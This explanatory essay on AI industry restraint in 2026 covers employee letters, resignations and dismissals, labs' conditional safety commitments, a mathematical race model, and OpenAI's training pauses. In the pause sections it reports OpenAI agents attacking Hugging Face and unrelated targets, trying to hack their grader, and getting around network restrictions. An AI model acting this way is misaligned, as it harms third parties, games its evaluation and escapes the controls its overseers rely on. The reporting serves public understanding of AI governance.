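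The statement was hardly a revolt against employers, since its signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. The Decoder found that the signatories disagreed in their published comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of a smaller company, Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and thought nobody was willing to stop alone.

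The signatures are a rough guide to how many employees would support restraint. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Andrew Trask's count from the evening of 28 July, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

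These shares probably understate support among researchers, since the staff numbers include salespeople, lawyers and other employees who aren't researchers, and more people signed later. Willison gives a later total of 1,324. Still, the shares are far below the nine in ten who threatened to leave OpenAI in 2023. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was conspicuously missing from the list, according to Mowshowitz. A saved copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 267 anonymous signatures out of 1,134, so nearly a quarter of these signatories preferred not to be named, even though a chief executive had signed the statement. Some may just have wanted to avoid publicity.

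The statement may have done more good by showing people what their competitors' staff thought. Researchers at OpenAI who had assumed that Anthropic would never slow down could now see that its chief executive and several of its founders had signed, as had their own chief scientist. Schulman gave this as one of his reasons for signing. Researchers in competing companies have fewer chances to ask their rivals in person than the biologists of 1974 had.

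### Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He thought that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it well but had convinced themselves that they must reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

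Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him, which was more unusual than his accusation. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years is above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down". He said commercial incentives and the fear of less responsible competitors had kept them from doing so.

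Coxon had less evidence than his language suggested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what pressure would do later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had also been at the company for only four months. His colleagues' statements carry more weight because they knew the safety work better and had to keep working at the company after making them.

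The posts reached more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with much the same complaint, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since Americans had turned against data centres in the months before Coxon resigned. He also points out that a warning can spread because it is already spreading, so its reach is weak evidence of whether it is true. If he is right, employees cannot count on this much attention again.

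Within a week Amodei had published his essay calling for a slower pace and told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, thinks this agreement changed nothing, because Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary and Amodei ruled out halting. This is too harsh, because Anthropic also promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with employee-like access. But the promise came only four days after the resignation, so Anthropic had probably begun work on the policy earlier, and Coxon may have affected the timing of the announcement more than the policy's content.

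### Policies that researchers say they changed

In the Axios report *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) makes the best case that researchers have real influence over their employers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a political group that favours AI development after some of the company's researchers publicly criticised it. Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI away from resisting regulation. The company had recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill requiring independent audits. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

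OpenAI had taken a very different position two years earlier, when it opposed California's SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful models. Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote to the bill's sponsor that the company's complaints "do not seem in good faith", as Fortune (2024) reported. The company ignored them. The critics in 2026 were current employees, and Curi attributes their influence to the scarcity of top researchers. One OpenAI investor said that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people.

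However, researchers have an obvious reason to claim credit, and OpenAI disputes that they deserve it. A spokesperson said the company's positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. Curi's sources also thought executives were adapting to public hostility and the safety incidents, and that once executives expected some regulation, they preferred to help write it. All these pressures pushed in the same direction in 2026, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. A better test of researchers' influence would be a case in which they wanted restraint and the public did not care.

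None of these changes made a company train a model more slowly. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released on 28 August, a month after its chief scientist and hundreds of his colleagues signed the July statement, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). This broke no promise, because the signatories had made none, but it suggests that researchers have had more success influencing their employers' politics than their employers' research.

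Influence over politics may still be the more useful kind. If staff persuaded OpenAI to pause alone, its competitors could continue, whereas an audit law that OpenAI supports would apply to those competitors too. In 1977, by contrast, American biologists lobbied against a law that would have bound companies as well as universities.

### How candidates might spread safety practices

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei described how competition for staff could make companies safer. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks candidates who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He sees this as part of a "Race to the Top",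 in which market forces push companies towards better practices.

A company that neglects safety can lose a candidate who objects, whatever other scientists think of the company. Unlike the loss of peer esteem, this penalty doesn't require the people who impose it to agree with or even know one another. It also requires no agreement between companies. But it can work only if candidates can see the company's safety practices and care about them, and if the company can't easily hire someone as good.

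Suppose that a company would lose n candidates a year by not adopting a practice. Each would have been worth v to it, the person it hires instead is worth r, and adopting the practice costs c a year. The company gains by adopting it when

n × (v − r) > c

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company that refuses researchers' demands loses ten candidates worth $30 million each and replaces them with people worth $10 million each. Refusing costs it $200 million, so it should adopt a programme of outside evaluation that costs $50 million. A six-month halt in training that costs $2 billion would be justified only if at least 100 such candidates would otherwise go elsewhere. If the replacements are worth $28 million each, refusing the demands of ten candidates costs only $20 million, which is less than the cost of the evaluation programme.

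Visible practices spread most easily this way. A candidate can read a published safety policy or ask whether outside evaluators work in the building. But restraint that candidates never hear about, such as quietly abandoning a dangerous line of research, doesn't help a company recruit them. A company could also adopt only the visible part of a practice, such as a published policy, and neglect the rest.

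It is harder to establish how many candidates care. Anthropic's share of signatories in July was about three times OpenAI's and five times Google's, which is consistent with Amodei's claim that cautious people choose Anthropic. But this sorting could eventually weaken the mechanism, because once the people who care most about safety have gathered at one company, the others can recruit from those who care less. Researchers also choose employers for their computing power and the chance to work on the best models, and a company that held back could offer less of both.

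Amodei acknowledges that the mechanism works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. Anthropic would therefore lose some of its power to improve other companies if it slowed down enough to fall behind. He thinks it would keep some influence even then, and says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

So far the only evidence for this is one chief executive's recollection, and he has an interest in believing that his company's success makes the world safer. Recent events are hard to read as support. On 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay, Altman promised to give evaluators employee-like access. Competitors evidently match one another's visible practices, but job candidates could not have carried the message between the companies within a day. The dates on which each company adopted each practice, along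 with the reasons candidates gave for turning down offers, would be better evidence.

### Shares, secrets and replaceable staff

Employees who are hard to replace have leverage only if they are willing to use it, and their pay discourages them from doing so. AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which employees receive only after working for a certain time. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any, and told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as severely. Few of his colleagues could have left at so little financial cost, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and an employee of several years might have had a fortune in them. However, employees who have already made a fortune by selling shares can find it easier to leave, because they no longer need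 the salary.

Confidentiality also weakens employees. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that signatories of the 2024 letter complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies. Employees can say that they are frightened, as Hubinger did, but they usually cannot publish the test result that frightened them, so outsiders must either trust the warning or dismiss it.

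Most employees are also much easier to replace than the few whom journalists write about. Anthropic had more than 5,000 other employees and could find someone else to do Coxon's work. A researcher who alone understands an important method has far more power, but such a person often holds a senior post and shares responsibility for the decisions that others object to. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. If that is true, a lack of worry among senior employees does not explain why the companies keep going.

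### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. A week later the three gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July signatories adopted.

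Each of them described different circumstances:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says the company told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, that it failed to do so, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.
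- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning and notice if it is planning something harmful. He says that senior people at OpenAI knew about the work and that he removed sensitive details from anything he shared.

All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

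OpenAI says that its investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It has not disclosed what the violations were.

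An outsider can't settle this. The researchers have given a specific account, but they chose what to include in it. A company that must protect test results and the security of its models needs to trust the people who handle them, and it may have legal reasons for not publishing the details of a dismissal. But even if OpenAI was right about all three, employees who haven't been told which rule their colleagues broke will probably avoid anything similar, including legitimate conversations with outside evaluators. In their letter, the researchers ask the company to explain clearly how staff may work with such organisations, which OpenAI could do without discussing anyone's case.

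Balesni's work is the closest thing in 2026 to what Berg was doing in 1974. Balesni was trying to get competitors to agree not to develop a kind of AI system that researchers thought dangerous, models whose reasoning nobody could follow. Berg and Cohen could discuss their experiments freely because neither had an employer who might object. Balesni needed his company's permission to discuss similar work with other companies, and he could lose his job if managers decided he had exceeded it. Whatever happened in his case, researchers can now negotiate restraint with their counterparts elsewhere only as long as their employers allow it.

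### Resigning or staying to argue

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving or by staying and complaining. He saw that these responses can work against each other, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would also have complained most effectively.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, written at the time of the whistleblowers' 2024 letter, describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter that AI companies are in danger of repeating. Each company hired idealistic people to build safeguards, lost interest as commercial pressure grew, and broke up the team after some of its members spoke out. When safety researchers resign, managers have less need to break up their teams. OpenAI lost several of its best-known safety researchers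 in 2024, and they had no part in the company's later arguments about regulation, in which serving staff seem to have made some difference.

The effect of a resignation also depends on where the researcher goes next. Leike's resignation moved a cautious researcher from OpenAI to another frontier AI company, Anthropic, where he still worked when he signed the July statement. By Amodei's reasoning, this puts pressure on OpenAI, but it also helps Anthropic build stronger models. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). That avoids helping a competitor, but it gives up any influence he might have had at another company.

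When Coxon resigned, Anthropic lost little internal criticism, because he had just arrived and did not work on safety. His departure also prompted Hubinger, Marks and Benton to say in public what they had presumably been saying at work, so it added to the pressure from inside, at least for a few weeks. If Hubinger had also resigned, the headlines would have been larger, but someone else would have had to take over Anthropic's alignment research, possibly someone less willing to admit that it had no plan. Marks said he stays because he hopes his work will make the worst outcomes less likely.

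Staying also has a weakness, since every employee can give the same reason for it. Coxon asked other researchers whether they should stay quiet because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to "call for different conditions". Managers have little reason to grant those conditions to people who intend to stay whatever happens. OpenAI's employees got their way in 2023 because they jointly said in advance what would make them leave. Nobody has yet organised a similar threat over training a particular model. It would probably need far more than the tenth of Anthropic's staff who signed in July. People at several companies would also need to make the threat at once, or those who left might strengthen a competitor.

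## Company safety commitments that depend on what competitors do

Only an AI company's management can promise restraint, though employees can push for it. Several companies have published such promises since 2018. Most of those in force by 2026 were conditional commitments, meaning promises of restraint that apply or lapse depending on what competitors do. The biologists' letter of 1974 had no such condition, so a scientist who saw a rival break the moratorium had no agreed right to resume work. The value of a company's promise depends on who decides whether it applies, what triggers it, what releases the company from it and who can check.

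### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In April 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit with no products for sale, it published a charter for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI might become a race with no time for precautions, so it said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

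This was a generous promise to make to a competitor. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was close enough and had the right values, and the charter gave outsiders no way to challenge its decision. OpenAI could therefore avoid keeping the promise by distrusting its rivals. It also wrote in the charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have enough influence, which gave it a lasting reason to keep competing.

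OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still mentioned the clause in 2023. Euronews (2026) reported that by April 2026 the company had published new principles without it. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring." Someone who believes this has little reason to help a single project finish first. OpenAI never publicly invoked the clause in the eight years it was in effect.

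### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from biological laboratories, and required stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case.

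The capability of Anthropic's own models triggered the promise, whatever competitors were doing, but there were exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state. From October 2024, a footnote also let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

The policy never led to an announced pause, but it affected what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company introduced its third level of safeguards, mainly to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that it managed this alone at a reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic also disclosed small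 lapses, including finishing one set of tests three days late and leaving some basic techniques out of others.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge. It gave three reasons:

- It could not tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended.
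- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. A study by the research organisation RAND had found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

An argument about competition lay behind all three. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

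Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the pledge before it had required a pause, so it is hard to know whether Anthropic would have kept it if that had meant a major sacrifice. Anthropic argues that it could have kept the pledge in name by setting easy requirements for the higher levels, and that changing the policy openly was more honest. That is fair, but a pledge to stop matters most when competitors are going ahead, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop in that case.

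### What Anthropic promises now

An appendix to the 2026 policy lists three promises that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."
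- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises leave out what is probably the most likely case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. One careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise to match the others. Secrecy can have much the same effect, because Anthropic only has to wait if it has strong evidence about its competitors. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Amodei went a little further in November, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build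 AI safely, though the company would still make that judgement itself.

Anthropic's promise to be careful when it is ahead also gives it a reason to get ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example leads competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt safer practices. He thinks the safer practices don't justify the race because the standard Anthropic sets is "woefully inadequate".

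### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's revision, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. It announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions would keep OpenAI from dropping to the lowest standard, but it could meet the last one by being only slightly more careful than a reckless rival.

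Google DeepMind's condition is vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended some of its safeguards to the whole industry because, it said, they would do society little good unless everyone used them. Its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols." It did not specify which organisations, or how many, had to act first.

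Both companies had signed a firmer text in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul organised by the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below the threshold. The text has no exception for what competitors do, but each company sets its own thresholds and could base them on how much its model adds to the danger that other companies have already created. Unless the text is read in some such way, Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with it.

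| Promise | What triggers restraint | Who decides | What releases the company | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A trustworthy rival is close to AGI | OpenAI | Judging the rival too distant or untrustworthy | Nobody named |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Its models outgrow its safeguards | Anthropic's management and board | An extreme emergency; from 2024, a rival without equivalent safeguards | Mostly Anthropic's own reports |
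| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A risk passes the company's own threshold | Each company | No exception for competitors | The public, apart from sensitive details |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability | Internal councils | Other organisations not adopting similar protocols | Governments, if the company informs them |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" capability | Management, advised by an internal group and overseen by the board | A rival's high-risk release without comparable safeguards | The public, through OpenAI's own notices |
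| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | A clear lead, or careful competitors | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | Losing the lead, or one careless competitor | Outside reviewers, for some reports |

Anthropic's 2026 policy has the most developed checks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who oversee the company's public mission, must both approve any decision to go ahead that rests largely on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous. Outside experts must review the risk report on a highly capable model if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request these reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. But reviewers can only publish an opinion, and a separate annual review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.

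Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. But Anthropic deals with such laws in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI does so in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which can go beyond legal requirements. Both companies' promises about competitors are in their voluntary documents, so it is doubtful that a regulator could enforce them.

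### A model of the race

Anthropic feared that the least careful developers would set the pace. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar race mathematically, with n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

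Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so that each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

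s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this value is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The danger therefore rises with the number of teams and their enmity. It falls as μ grows, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

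| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. The winner among many teams is then likely to be strong, and strong teams have no need to take risks.

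In a model of an AI race where every team's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is how much a team minds a rival winning. Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous in this model because a team that sees it is barely ahead will take less care. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead follows the same logic. OpenAI's charter clause, by contrast, amounted to a promise of low enmity towards any rival it trusted.

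AI companies are probably close to the bottom row of the table, since they publish test scores for their models and hire one another's researchers. Letting outsiders inspect them could still help. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the dangerous knowledge is about capability, whereas an inspector could report on safety, and competitors who trusted those reports would have less reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy about capability can make agreements harder to reach, and they suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust to reduce the danger.

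The paper also lists some of the model's simplifications. Real teams have vague information, dislike some rivals more than others and adjust to one another over time. The model has one race with one winner, while several AI companies can make money at once. It has no government, though a reader proposed adding a regulator in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Another suggestion there was that developers may need to be safe in some respects for their systems to work at all. The model also treats each team as one person, so nobody can resign, sue or take what they know to a rival.

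### When companies are likelier to cooperate

The race model treats competition as fixed, but companies can change what they gain or lose by holding back. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five conditions that make cooperation likelier: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. An inequality shows how they fit together. If a company thinks a competitor will hold back with probability p, it does better to hold back too when

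p × (B − T) > (1 − p) × (R − A)

where B is what the company gets if both hold back, T if it races while the competitor holds back, R if both race, and A if it holds back alone. High trust means a high p. Shared upside raises B, low advantage lowers T, shared downside lowers R, and low exposure raises A.

As an invented example, let the company's payoff be B = 10 if both companies hold back, T = 8 if only its competitor does, R = 4 if both race, and A = 0 if it holds back alone. The company should then hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its competitor will too. A conditional commitment reduces the loss from holding back alone, because the company can start racing again soon after its competitor does. If that raises A to 3, the company needs to be only a little more than one-third sure. This is the best argument for conditional commitments. It suggests that Anthropic's new promises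 could in principle encourage more restraint elsewhere than its old one, which let a careless competitor take the lead.

But trust helps only if B is greater than T. If T were 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the competitor did, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. More trust would not help in a single round, and somebody would have to change the payoffs, for example by fining the company that raced. Biotechnology companies did not face this problem with the NIH's precautions, which were worth taking even if competitors ignored them. A conditional commitment also reduces a company's exposure only if it notices quickly that a competitor has resumed, and AI companies cannot see one another's training runs.

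### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced work, without waiting for competitors, after its AI agents had taken unauthorised actions online. The most serious case was the July attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the first pause. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. The pause did not cover all research. OpenAI soon restored a limited way to run code and reviewed each project separately. At publication, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold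 while it trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that they behaved as intended.

The second pause came after an agent got around OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the company would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences to look for others. OpenAI later stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the pause ended on 1 October, after eleven days.

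OpenAI wrote in August that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how much the work cost. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. The monitoring continues to use computing power after a pause ends, and a competitor that monitors its models less closely uses less.

Much of this looks like ordinary repair. OpenAI's systems had failed, other organisations had suffered, and Kahn reports that some of the agents' attacks had affected government websites in the United States and Australia. A company in that position would have had to fear lawsuits and regulation even without competitors. OpenAI paused again in September because its earlier repairs had not worked, and resumed once it had made new ones. It also continued with the model that worried it most. On 1 September,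 two weeks after disclosing the first pause, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it.

OpenAI also showed some restraint. No law appears to have required it to stop, and none of its main competitors is known to have stopped at the same time. The hold on its largest planned run is the best evidence of restraint, because OpenAI was responding partly to what future models might do and wanted evidence about their behaviour as well as better security. On 28 September, during the second pause, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

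According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI's two pauses count against this claim, but they lasted less than four weeks in total, which is too short to show what a company would do if stopping meant losing its lead. A better test would be a company that stopped because it thought its next model too dangerous, even though its safeguards were working, and did not resume as a competitor caught up.

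OpenAI decided when each pause began and ended. It published the details of the first, two-week pause only after it was over, and outsiders had little means of checking what work had stopped. In November it began a pilot with assessors from four organisations, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors might be able to confirm a future pause if OpenAI gives them access to the relevant work.

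OpenAI does not seem to want to rely on stopping alone again. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that their essay argues a company that pauses alone can fall behind its competitors. Altman and Brockman want the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but have not yet proposed an exact threshold or a way to pass it.

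## The September 2026 endorsements of a slowdown and the antitrust lawsuit

By the time Altman and Brockman proposed their limits, people had been arguing for almost three months about whether competing AI companies may slow down together. The argument began on 12 September 2026, when leaders of four rival companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, and four of the companies' customers sued six days later.

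### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that morning and gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. Since about the summer, AI systems had been doing much more of the work of building their successors, and he feared that progress would outpace people's ability to control the results. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents, when they broke into Hugging Face's servers, had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

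He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier AI company would admit embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some of this was legally difficult and would need government support.
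- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to giving the evaluators access, including offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei called on governments to require the same of other companies, but he didn't make Anthropic's promise conditional on their agreement. That made it firmer than the promises in Anthropic's February policy, most of which depended on what competitors did.

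### What the other companies endorsed

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. This was a surprise because his company had been missing from the employees' statement in July. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but that "the details need working through".

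| Company | What its leader endorsed | What the company committed itself to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All three steps | Embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI | Pacing, and a federal framework of safety rules | Embedded evaluators |
| SpaceXAI | Amodei's essay in general | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind | The direction of the essay | Nothing |

None of the four appears to have promised to delay a particular model or to improve its models at a particular rate. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, named two kinds of experiment and stopped doing them. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company was keeping to a limit, but no limit existed in September.

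The endorsements still went further than anything that followed the 2023 letter, which no chief executive of a leading company had signed. The same day, Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The delay probably eased the pressure to impress investors, though delaying a share sale does not slow research.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

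The customers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, but not Meta. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide.

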